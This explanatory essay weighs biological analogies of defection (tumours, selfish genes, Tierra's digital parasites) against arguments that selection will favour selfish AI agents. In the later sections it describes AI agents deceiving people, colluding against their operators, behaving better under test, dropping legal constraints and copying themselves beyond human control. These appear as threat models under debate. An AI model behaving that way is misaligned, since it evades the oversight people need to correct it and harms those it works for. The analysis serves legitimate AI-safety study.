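# Where biological analogies of defection break down for populations of AI agents

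## Defection in bodies and genomes, and the comparison with AI

In evolutionary biology, defection is behaviour by a member of a cooperative group that benefits the member, or its copies, at the group's expense. Bodies are cooperative groups of cells, and genomes are cooperative groups of genes. Cells cooperate by dividing only when the tissue needs new cells, and a tumour forms when one line of cells keeps dividing regardless. The genes in a genome normally have the same odds of reaching the next generation, but some raise their own odds while harming the animal or plant that carries them. Biologists call such genes selfish, but the word refers only to this effect and not to motives, which genes and cells do not have.

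Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect selection to produce similar defectors among AI agents, which are AI models given tools and instructions to carry out tasks over many steps. Companies run many copies of the same agent, alter some and keep the versions that do well, a process that resembles reproduction and selection. Other writers think crops and farm animals are the better comparison, because people choose which AI systems to copy. It is hard to judge between these comparisons without knowing what makes defection advantageous in a body or a genome, and what usually stops it.

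### A tumour as a line of cells

Every human body starts as one fertilised egg, so its cells begin with the same genes. Copying errors (mutations) accumulate as the cells divide, and now and then a mutation lets a cell divide more often, or survive when it would normally have died. That cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours. The descendants inherit the mutation, some of them pick up further ones, and the fastest-growing line makes up more and more of the tissue. These mutations spread because of their immediate effects on cell division and survival, even though the tumour may later kill the body on which its cells depend. The line then usually dies too.

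In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as cheating, their word for defection. They define cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cell higher fitness (success in surviving and leaving copies), not as an evolved strategy. They name five such rules. Cells in a healthy body limit their own division, die when the body's controls require it, keep to a specialised job, take a regulated share of oxygen and nutrients, and maintain the material around them. Tumour cells can break any of these rules. Many never mature into a working cell type. Some release signals that make new blood vessels grow towards them, and some produce enzymes that dissolve the surrounding material and open a path into other tissue.

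Aktipis and colleagues class uncontrolled division and failure to die as "demographic" cheating, and other kinds, such as drawing on a common supply while no longer contributing to it, as "economic". Every case of cancer or cancer-like growth in their review showed both. They found such growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. Animals appear to be the most prone, although researchers have studied them far more closely than the other groups. Even animal bodies mostly keep these growths under control. In more than 9,000 post-mortems they cite, cancer turned up in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds.

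### A gene that beats the fair draw

Most animals carry two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and each sperm or egg gets only one. Meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, normally gives each version a 50% chance of being passed on. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) calls genes that get into more than half of the sperm or eggs segregation distorters. Geneticists also call these genes drivers and the process meiotic drive.

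The best-known driver in mammals is the t-haplotype, a block of genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a male with one t-haplotype and one ordinary chromosome 17 passes the t-haplotype to 90–100% of his offspring. The review *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* (2023) explains that such a male makes both types of sperm in equal numbers, but genes in the t block make products that disrupt control of the sperm tail. Sperm that carry the block also carry a partial antidote. Sperm without it move vigorously but make little progress.

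Maize has a driver that works through eggs instead. Female meiosis produces four cells, but only one becomes the egg. A chromosome variant called Ab10 moves early to the end of the dividing cell where the egg will form. Plants with one copy pass it to about 70–83% of their offspring.

A driver can harm its carriers and still spread. Suppose it reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring, whether the carrier is male or female. An ordinary gene reaches 50%, so the driver leaves 1.8 times as many copies per offspring. While it is rare, it will therefore spread even if carriers have 40% fewer young than other animals, since 1.8 × 0.6 is 1.08, which is above 1. The t-haplotype doesn't take over because mice with two copies die or are sterile. Presgraves and colleagues report that between none and about 30% of mice carry it, depending on the population. Maize plants with two copies of Ab10 also produce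 fewer seeds and less good pollen, and about 6% of maize lines have it.

### Why both arise

The geneticist Richard Lewontin used tumours and the driving mouse chromosome as examples in the same paper, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

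- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** The different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves as long as its members vary, the variation affects how fast they reproduce, and their offspring inherit it. Anything that meets these conditions can count as a member. The cells of one body meet them as soon as mutations make some cells divide faster than others and daughter cells inherit the difference. The two versions of a chromosome inside one male mouse also meet them when one is passed on more often than the other. In both cases, selection acts on heritable differences in copying within the group, regardless of how they affect the group as a whole.

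Lewontin pointed out that the conditions for natural selection are undemanding. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so a cultural one would do as well as a genetic one. They do not require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria in surplus broth undergo selection if one divides faster. They do not require living things either. Lewontin cites test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied RNA molecules with building blocks and a copying enzyme, and got mutant molecules that outgrew the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage therefore depended entirely on its surroundings, and this dependence also matters for AI agents running on a company's servers.

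### Selection at two levels

If defectors always outgrow cooperators inside a group, it is puzzling that any cooperative groups exist. The usual answer is that groups with more cooperators do better than other groups, and that this can outweigh the loss inside each one. An equation named after George Price keeps the accounts. For a population divided into groups it reads:

mean W × Δp = Cov(W_k, p_k) + E(W_k Δp_k)

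Here p is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and Δp is the change in that share over one generation. For group k, p_k is the share of cooperators, Δp_k is the change in that share, and W_k is the group's fitness, meaning the average number of offspring per member. Mean W is the same average for the whole population. E is an average across groups, weighted by their size. Cov, the covariance, is the average product of a group's deviation from mean fitness and its deviation from the mean share of cooperators. It is positive when the groups with more cooperators also grow faster.

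In a simple example, there are two groups of 100, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Each individual's fitness is 1, plus twice its group's share of cooperators, minus 0.5 if it cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 168 of 220 | 18 of 130 |
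| New share of cooperators | 76.4% | 13.8% |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups. Yet across the whole population it rises from 50% (100 of 200) to 53.1% (186 of 350), because group A has grown so much more than group B.

The equation splits that rise into a between-group part and a within-group part. The two groups have fitnesses of 2.2 and 1.3, each 0.45 away from the mean of 1.75, and their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5, so the covariance is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. The share falls by 0.036 inside group A and by 0.062 inside group B. Multiplying each change by its group's fitness gives −0.08 in both cases, so the average is also −0.08. The two parts add up to 0.135 − 0.08 = 0.055, and dividing by the mean fitness gives Δp = 0.031.

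The gain does not last if the groups keep growing by the same rule. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 58% in the third generation and is below half by the sixth. By then nearly everyone belongs to group A, so too little difference remains between groups to offset the steady fall in cooperators' share within them. Cooperation survives in the long run only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups or removes the defectors' advantage within them.

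The equation shows that group membership and success go together, but it cannot show that the group is the cause. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give the example of deer sorted into arbitrary herds. If fast deer survive better, herds with a high average speed will also do better, so the covariance is positive even though only each deer's own speed matters. Anyone who treats companies as the groups could make the same mistake of reading a correlation as a group effect. The version above also leaves out a term, which Shelton and Michod include, for changes in traits between parent and offspring. Biologists often set this term to zero, which is reasonable for genes but doubtful for anything that people rewrite between generations.

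### What holds defectors down

A **single-cell start** to each life renews the differences between groups. When a body grows from one cell, its cells are nearly identical, so almost all the variation lies between bodies. With the numbers above, if the 100 cooperators form one group and the 100 defectors form the other, as if each group had grown from a single founder, each cooperator leaves 2.5 offspring and each defector leaves 1. The overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 71.4% in one generation. If the same individuals are mixed evenly, with 50 cooperators in each group, the share falls to 42.9%.

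Mutation brings variation back as the body grows, and a **separate germ line** helps with this. Many animals set aside the cells that will make sperm and eggs early in development, so a mutant line in the liver may do very well for a while but has no route into the next generation. (Transmissible cancers, which pass between animals as living cells, are a rare exception.) But Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that many organisms that can live only as multicellular bodies thrive without either a single-cell start or a separate germ line, so something else must be limiting conflict among their cells.

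**Fair meiosis** does for genes roughly what the germ line does for cells. If every gene has the same 50% chance of entering a sperm or egg, a gene cannot gain on its rivals inside the body and can spread only by making the body more successful. *Mendel's First Law* (2022) notes that this rule holds for most genes in most of the sexual species geneticists have examined, even though any gene that breaks it could gain an advantage.

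Part of the reason is that a driver's success harms most other genes in the genome, so mutations that suppress it spread. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a driver called Dox on the X chromosome disables sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Presgraves and colleagues report that biologists rarely see this happen, because another gene, Nmy, suppresses Dox. Nmy began as a stray copy of Dox. Mathematical models in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) suggest that suppression is more likely, and spreads faster, the more a selfish gene harms the individual, so mildly harmful genes are more likely to escape it.

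**Programmed cell death** removes many of the body's defecting cells early. DNA damage, or a signal to divide at the wrong time, triggers a cell to destroy itself. Elephants have roughly 100 times as many cells as humans, and so far more chances for a cancer to begin, yet they die of cancer less often. They have multiple copies of TP53, a gene that helps trigger this self-destruction, while humans have one, and their cells die much more readily after DNA damage. Tissue structure also helps contain defecting cells. The lining of the gut consists of small pits, each with a few dividing cells at its base, and Aktipis and colleagues suggest that a mutant cell may have trouble spreading beyond its own pit.

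In **immune policing**, immune cells recognise and kill some of the tumour cells that get past other defences. Tumours often exploit this response, since inflammation can help them grow.

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, treat most of these mechanisms as cases of one thing. Enforcement, in their definition, is an action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour within an alliance. They write the selfishness that an enforcer experiences as

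y(a) = Σ β_i(a) × z_i(a)

where a is the enforcer's investment in enforcement, z_i is how selfishly partner i behaves, β_i is how much that partner's behaviour affects the enforcer, and the sum runs over all partners. An action enforces cooperation if y falls as a rises. That can happen through a lower β, as when a host shuts a bad partner out, or through a lower z, as when a silencing gene stops a selfish one from acting. Engelhardt and Taborsky have objected to so broad a use of the word, and to the failure to separate influence by helping from influence by harming. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected both points in a published reply.

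Two of their findings bear on AI, where the members of a group may share no ancestry. First, enforcement does not depend on kinship. The bobtail squid picks up light-producing bacteria from the sea in each generation and is only very distantly related to them, yet it eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour among them by keeping out or harming strains that do not glow. Second, being "in the same boat" is not enough to prevent selfishness. Genes in one genome share a single body's fate, yet even a little horizontal transfer (the passing of traits between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring) can favour selfish genes, because it lets them leave a lineage they are damaging. Ågren and Clark make the same point about sex. In a lineage that never mixes its genes with others, a selfish gene cannot move away from the genes it harms and tends to die out with them.

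Suppression can also fail. Ågren and colleagues describe honeybee workers whose offspring escape the other workers' policing and can make whole colonies collapse. They also describe an alpine plant that seems to have lost control of its mobile genes, which now make up more DNA than the entire genomes of some of its relatives. Enforcement is also a burden, and their models predict less of it where the burden is high.

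### The parts of an AI population

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers make a **base model** by training a neural network on text and other data. The numbers that result from training are the model's **weights**, which are stored in files that a computer can copy exactly. Many different products can run on one base model.

Each running copy of a model's weights is an **instance**. Thousands of instances may run from the same weights at once. Each has its own **prompt**, the text that gives it instructions and material to work on, and a working **memory** of the task so far. Many agents can also save notes to files that they or other instances read later. When an instance stops, its working memory is lost, but the saved notes and the weights remain. Running an instance does not ordinarily change its weights.

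**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, for instance to make it better at programming, and it produces a variant with different weights. A base model, its variants and their variants form a lineage. Two agents may therefore behave differently because their weights differ, or because they run on the same weights with different prompts or memories.

The obvious mapping on to biology treats instances as cells and weights as the genome:

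| Biology | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Instance | An instance does not divide; a person or a program starts another one |
| Genome | Weights | Prompts and memory also shape behaviour, and change while the weights stay fixed |
| Body | A group of instances working on a shared task | Its members may run on unrelated base models |
| Germ line | The stored weights that a developer trains further | The developer can also train on records of what instances did |
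| Driving gene | A prompt or note that spreads from agent to agent | Text can spread without any copying of weights |

On this mapping, a tumour would correspond to a variant whose instances multiply within a group and use up the group's computing time without doing its work. A driver might correspond to a note in shared memory that leads each agent reading it to pass it on, whether or not it helps with the task. These examples illustrate what the analogy implies, but they are not evidence that such variants or notes will spread.

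Whether AI systems reproduce depends on how they are described, and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has described them in two ways. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines children receiving AI devices loaded with the algorithms from their parents' devices, and argues that this simple copying would be enough reproduction for selection to work on. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's large language models as systems that show "persistence without descent". A developer retrains and updates them and carries the improvements into the next version, which he likens to the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Both accounts can be right because they concern different arrangements, but anything like a tumour would have much less opportunity to arise under the second.

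People who accept the biology still disagree about the mapping in five places.

1. **Who controls copying.** A cell contains the machinery for its own division. AI systems mostly depend on people, and on programs that people set up, to copy and run them. The dispute is over how far that dependence goes, and whether it will last.
2. **What selection by people favours.** Buyers and developers might select for honest, useful agents, or for agents that merely look that way and are hard to give up.
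3. **How traits vary and pass on.** Mutations are mostly small, rare accidents. Engineers change models on purpose, sometimes a great deal at once, and agents can also pick up traits from one another's text.
4. **Whether designed suppressors hold.** Cell death and gene silencing evolved alongside the defectors they restrain. People design the monitoring, access limits and shutdown procedures for AI, and can improve them by foresight, but may also leave gaps that selection finds.
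5. **Whether selection acts on agents or on firms.** Differences in success among individual agents may matter less than differences among the companies that build and run them, in which case the unit of selection (the kind of thing whose differing success in persisting or being copied changes the population) would be the firm.

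## The case that selection will favour selfish AI

Two papers make this case at length, and they differ over who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between states amounts to natural selection, and that it will favour selfish AI even while people still decide which systems to run. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), see the greatest danger in AI systems that copy themselves with no one in charge.

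### Competition as a form of selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, starts from the premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He adds that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people put in place. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

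Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, for anything that spreads its own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for sparing the cubs would lose out. An AI system that puts someone out of work by automating a task is often selfish in this sense too, so a reader could accept his conclusion about lost jobs and still doubt it about deception or loss of control. He is also mainly concerned with harm to people, and much less with harm to other agents in the same group, which would be closer to the harm a tumour does to the body it belongs to.

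He argues that selection will act on AI because AI will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users want them for different work and adapt them to it. Heredity, which he calls retention, will occur because developers modify existing models or reuse the same data and designs, and because agents can imitate earlier agents. Exact copying is unnecessary, since the Price equation requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. Fitness will differ because people adopt some systems more widely than others.

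Hendrycks's main example from outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users chose between browsers and engineers imitated the ones they chose, but no browser copied itself. Natural selection in Hendrycks's sense therefore includes selection by customers and developers, which many people would call artificial.

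Meeting Lewontin's conditions shows that some AI systems will spread more than others, but not that the selfish ones will. To argue that they will, Hendrycks points to traits that could help a system spread. Being useful is one, but merely appearing useful may work too. A company is more likely to get rid of a system it can easily switch off than one its daily operations depend on. A system that gains money and influence can do more for its owner and more to keep itself in use.

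His clearest example concerns side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. One company tells its agents never to break the law. A less scrupulous one tells its agents not to get caught, or to risk getting caught only when the fines would not exceed the profits. The second company's agents have all the options the first company's have, plus illegal ones. They may seldom use the illegal options, but when breaking the law is profitable, they outperform the first company's agents. Companies that want to stay competitive will then adopt the less constrained agents.

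How much an agent gains from being willing to break the law depends partly on the expected fine. Suppose, using invented figures, that an illegal shortcut earns 100, the authorities catch one offender in ten, and the fine is 500. The shortcut then costs 50 in fines on average, so the willing agent takes it and earns 50 more than an agent that cannot break the law. If the fine is 2,000, the average cost rises to 200, so the willing agent obeys the law and does exactly as well as the strict one. On average it never does worse, provided that it judges the odds correctly and that no customer will pay extra for an agent that cannot break the law. Hendrycks accepts that there are some economic incentives for safety, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

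He supports this with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and much harder to understand. Large language models acquired abilities their developers had neither planned nor foreseen. This record is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence for selfishness, since a system can be hard to understand without spreading at anyone's expense.

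The rest of the argument is a story about delegation, which Hendrycks labels hypothetical. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. They set vaguer goals, then give agents access to bank accounts and authority over other agents. Eventually AI systems design their successors, perhaps passing through many generations in minutes, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter much. By then, people have lost control of the copying. Hendrycks allows that global coordination could stop the process by removing the competition that drives it.

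### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection also produces cooperation. Vampire bats feed blood to group members that found none that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a colony. Hendrycks concludes that the mechanisms behind this cooperation mostly would not make AI systems treat people well.

Reciprocity works when helping someone brings help in return, from that individual or from others who hear about it. It can make even selfish individuals cooperate, but only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks people would have little to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves. He compares people in that position to ravens, which humans seldom bother to cooperate with.

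**Kin selection** favours helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. The usual condition is

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Between an AI system and a human, r is close to zero, so selection of this kind would not favour any help that costs the AI system something. AI systems have far more in common with one another, above all when they are instances of one model, and Hendrycks expects kin selection to make them favour their own kind over people.

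Group selection would protect people only if groups that included humans did better than groups that did not. Hendrycks argues that once AI systems outperform humans at every task, groups made up entirely of AI systems would outcompete mixed groups. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, often help members of their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

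He also considers whether more intelligent systems might become more moral. For this to protect people, moral claims would have to be true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones would have to be good for humans, and AI systems would have to act on them. He thinks each of these might hold, but that relying on all of them would be reckless.

These arguments concern cooperation that arises without anyone imposing it. Enforcement, like the bobtail squid's control of its bacteria, needs neither kinship nor goodwill. Hendrycks largely agrees. He argues that selection will not protect people unaided. He considers incentives, built-in consciences and institutions that let cooperators band together against defectors more promising than cooperation that arises on its own, though he thinks each has flaws and that people would need several at once.

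He is less clear about how AI systems would treat each other. When discussing kinship and groups, he expects them to cooperate among themselves, but elsewhere he warns of a world of AI systems in perpetual conflict. Both could be true if they cooperated within groups and fought between them. For a company running thousands of agents, cooperation and conflict pose different problems. Agents that favour one another might collude against the company. Agents in conflict would waste its computing time or spoil each other's work, which resembles cancer much more closely than collusion does.

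### Breeders and ecosystems

Virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a **breeder scenario**, people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an **ecosystem scenario**, AI systems copy themselves without human control, and selection favours whatever persists and spreads.

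Breeding of this sort is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the full paper, gives the examples of Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best variants. AutoML-Zero started with simple mathematical operations and evolved short programs that reproduced basic ideas of machine learning. In each case the developers decided what counted as success.

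According to the same summary, the three researchers think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe. In the ecosystem scenario, they argue, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. Selfish copiers would not need great intelligence for this, since even the rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. They could also do harm without hostile aims, as cyanobacteria did when these microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen through photosynthesis and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier life. Because people and AI systems draw on some of the same resources, the researchers expect any efficient self-copier to divert some that people need.

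In the market Hendrycks describes, each company breeds its own agents, but no company chooses the criteria that decide whose agents spread through the economy, so the market fits neither scenario neatly. People control each act of copying but not the overall result. Hendrycks can therefore predict selfish AI before any system copies itself, while Müller and colleagues expect the worst outcomes only after people lose control of copying.

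Different findings would count against each version. The ecosystem scenario would be much weaker if AI systems could not copy themselves without human help, but the early steps of Hendrycks's argument would be unaffected. Regulation that stopped companies from gaining an advantage by loosening their agents' constraints would weaken Hendrycks's argument most, but it would do little about a system that was already copying itself beyond regulators' control.

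It may also be hard to tell when one scenario has given way to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model, not just the model, has become capable of evolving.

### How breeding could still fail

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares today's AI systems to domesticated species, whose breeders can select for docility. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeding can go wrong even when people control it.

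Part of their reason is that developers have to judge complex systems by what they do. Müller and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. It can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it 10 million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. Even a test of 100,000 tasks would miss the problem more than a third of the time. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. If it behaves better under test, more testing of the same kind will not help much.

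Farmers also judge their animals by behaviour, and this has worked well for them. But a dangerous bull is only one animal, while a fault in a model's weights is present in every instance that runs on them.

The other reason concerns what breeders select for. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that plant and animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect how well they can control reproduction, so a cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which the researchers argue makes a system both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

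A standard equation from animal breeding shows what this claim requires. When breeders select on two traits at once, here intelligence and controllability, the change in controllability over one generation is

Δcontrol = C × s_int + V × s_con

Here s_int and s_con are the strengths of selection for intelligence and for controllability, V is the heritable variation in controllability, and C measures how much the two traits vary together. If C is zero, as it roughly is for milk yield and escape, breeders can select for milk yield as strongly as they like without making the animals more likely to escape. If more intelligent variants tend to be less controllable, C is negative. With C at −0.5, V at 1 and s_int at 1, controllability falls if s_con is below 0.5.

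The claim therefore requires a negative C and too little direct selection for controllability. One reason to expect too little selection is the trade-off Müller and colleagues describe between usefulness and controllability, since a developer who insists on control gives up some performance. The sign of C is harder to settle. More intelligent systems are surely more *able* to deceive and escape. Hendrycks contrasts them with a nuclear meltdown, in which radiation may spread but does not plan around the people trying to contain it. But more intelligent systems may not be more *likely* to try, because they may also understand their instructions better. Still, greater ability makes any remaining tendency to escape more dangerous, even if that tendency does not grow.

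Müller and colleagues also think a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario. An agent that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it could use to obtain further abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. Selection would then favour variants that got through any gap in people's control. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, but say this is not yet a result of evolution.

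Their call for immediate regulation rests partly on the precautionary principle. They argue that when expert opinion includes the collapse of society among the possible outcomes, governments should plan for the worst outcome in that range. Someone who thought the ecosystem scenario unlikely could still accept this argument, which supports acting early but is not evidence that selection will produce selfish AI.

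### Parasites in Tierra

Much of that evidence comes from digital evolution, in which small programs reproduce and mutate inside a computer. The best-known experiment is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. In most earlier simulations, the experimenter's software selected which programs survived and then copied them. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wanted programs that copied themselves, so he would not have to set the selection criteria in advance. In Müller and colleagues' terms, Tierra was an ecosystem scenario by design.

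Its programs lived in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns running. A program could read and run its neighbours' code but could write only in its own memory. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting mostly with those that were old or had made many errors. Programs mutated through random changes to their code.

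Ray began each run with a single program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. It searched the memory for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, worked out its length from their positions, and reserved a free block of that size. Its copying routine then filled the block one instruction at a time, and the program split off the copy, which received its own processor. The first copy took 839 steps and each later one took 813. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 copies had filled the available memory.

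A single changed bit was enough to produce a parasite, by turning the pattern that marked the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. A program with this error calculated its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring, the parasite, had no copying routine. When the parasite searched for one, the search continued into neighbouring memory. If a complete program was close enough, the parasite used that program's routine to copy itself. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run.

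The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and copied faster. They could not take over completely because, as hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine, made errors and were removed by the reaper. The hosts then recovered. Over longer runs, more types evolved in response to one another.

| Program | Length (instructions) | What it did |
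|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself unaided |
| Parasite | 45 | Borrowed a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Kept the 45-instruction parasite from spreading |
| New parasite | 51 | Got round the host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over a parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copied itself only when next to a similar program |
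| Cheater | 27 | Sat between two social programs and captured control as it passed between them |

The hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Ray thinks this relatedness allowed social programs to evolve. These programs saved space by relying on their neighbours to return control to them, and were 24% shorter than the ancestor. The cheaters then exploited this reliance, even though the social programs were closely related. The cheaters fit the definition of defection better than the first parasites do, because the parasites' hosts had not been cooperating with anyone.

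Adding a parasite also helped preserve diversity in one of Ray's experiments. He ran a community of programs of 20 different lengths for 30 million steps, after which only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 lengths survived, counting the parasite. Some of his communities died out in long runs, but he attributes this to mutations piling up faster than the programs could copy themselves accurately, not to parasites or cheaters.

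### What a sealed simulation can show

Tierra is strong evidence that parasitism and cheating need no biology, intelligence or intention. Ray designed none of the parasites, and the first kind was simpler than the program it exploited. Tierra also showed that hosts' resistance may not last, since a new parasite eventually overcame it. But none of the 14 other parasites Ray tested of the same length as the new one could invade the resistant hosts.

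The results depended heavily on rules Ray set. Parasites could borrow copying routines only because he let programs run each other's code. In the communities he studied most closely, he also allocated processor time in a way that favoured short programs, which helped a 45-instruction parasite against an 80-instruction host. When he favoured long programs instead, programs usually grew longer, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. He gave the programs no goal, but his rule for allocating processor time still influenced what evolved. A company that decides how much computing time its agents receive, and what they can read and run, has similar influence.

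Avida, another digital evolution system that Müller and colleagues discuss, differed in keeping each program in protected memory and rewarding programs for performing logic tasks. The Brighter Side of News reports that conflict arose there too. Setting the rewards, as a breeder does, was therefore not enough to prevent it.

Ray also designed Tierra's programming language to be easy to evolve. Ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks the program. Ray's language had only 32 instructions, and its programs found one another's code by matching patterns rather than by exact addresses, so a random change was more likely to leave a working program. How often useful variants arose in Tierra is therefore a poor guide to how often they would arise in other software.

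Ray ran everything on a simulated computer partly for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Inside the simulation they were only data, no more dangerous than a text file. He added that the worry might be unnecessary, since real machine code might be too brittle to evolve much.

Tierra had no counterpart to the real networks and people that deployed AI agents deal with. Its programs had no people to deceive, so it does not directly support the prediction that evolving AI would manipulate people. It also had no one to notice a parasite, delete it and correct the rule that had let it in. It cannot show whether AI systems would start copying themselves without human control, because Ray wrote that ability into the first program.

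## The case that AI is bred, not wild

Hendrycks counts selection by customers and developers as natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that his prediction of selfish AI depends on this classification. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But dogs and dairy cows also meet those conditions, and centuries of selection have made these animals tamer. Boudry and Friederich think people are breeding AI in much the same way.

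### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet, and the processes that meet them can have little else in common. To sort these processes, Boudry and Friederich use a scheme from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith places each population at a point in an imaginary "Darwinian space". Each axis measures one feature, such as how accurately members of the population copy themselves, how far their success depends on their own traits rather than luck, or whether small changes in a trait usually make small differences to success.

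The paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, such as most wild animals, are near one corner. They reproduce accurately but not perfectly, small changes have small effects, and well-adapted individuals leave more offspring. Marginal cases are further away. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate. Cells in a healthy body multiply, but their survival doesn't depend on differences in fitness. On this scheme, a tumour is a population of cells that has moved towards that corner, because the fastest-dividing lines have begun to take over.

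AI development differs from the paradigm cases in several ways:

| Feature | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and sex | Unclear: copying errors, or designers' trial and error |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Origin of traits | A few parents | Competitors' products as well as earlier versions |
| What decides success | Survival and reproduction in the wild | The purposes of developers, customers and regulators |

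Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the purposes of the people doing the selecting. Even when new variants arise at random, a breeder who chooses among them decides where the process leads. The more a process is guided by intelligent planning, the less Darwinian it is, and the less reason we have to expect it to give AI the habits of wild animals.

### Two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. When he argues that selection will act on AI, he uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes a farmer choosing which bull to breed. When he says that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores this distinction because it has little theoretical importance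 in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is crucial to which traits will spread.

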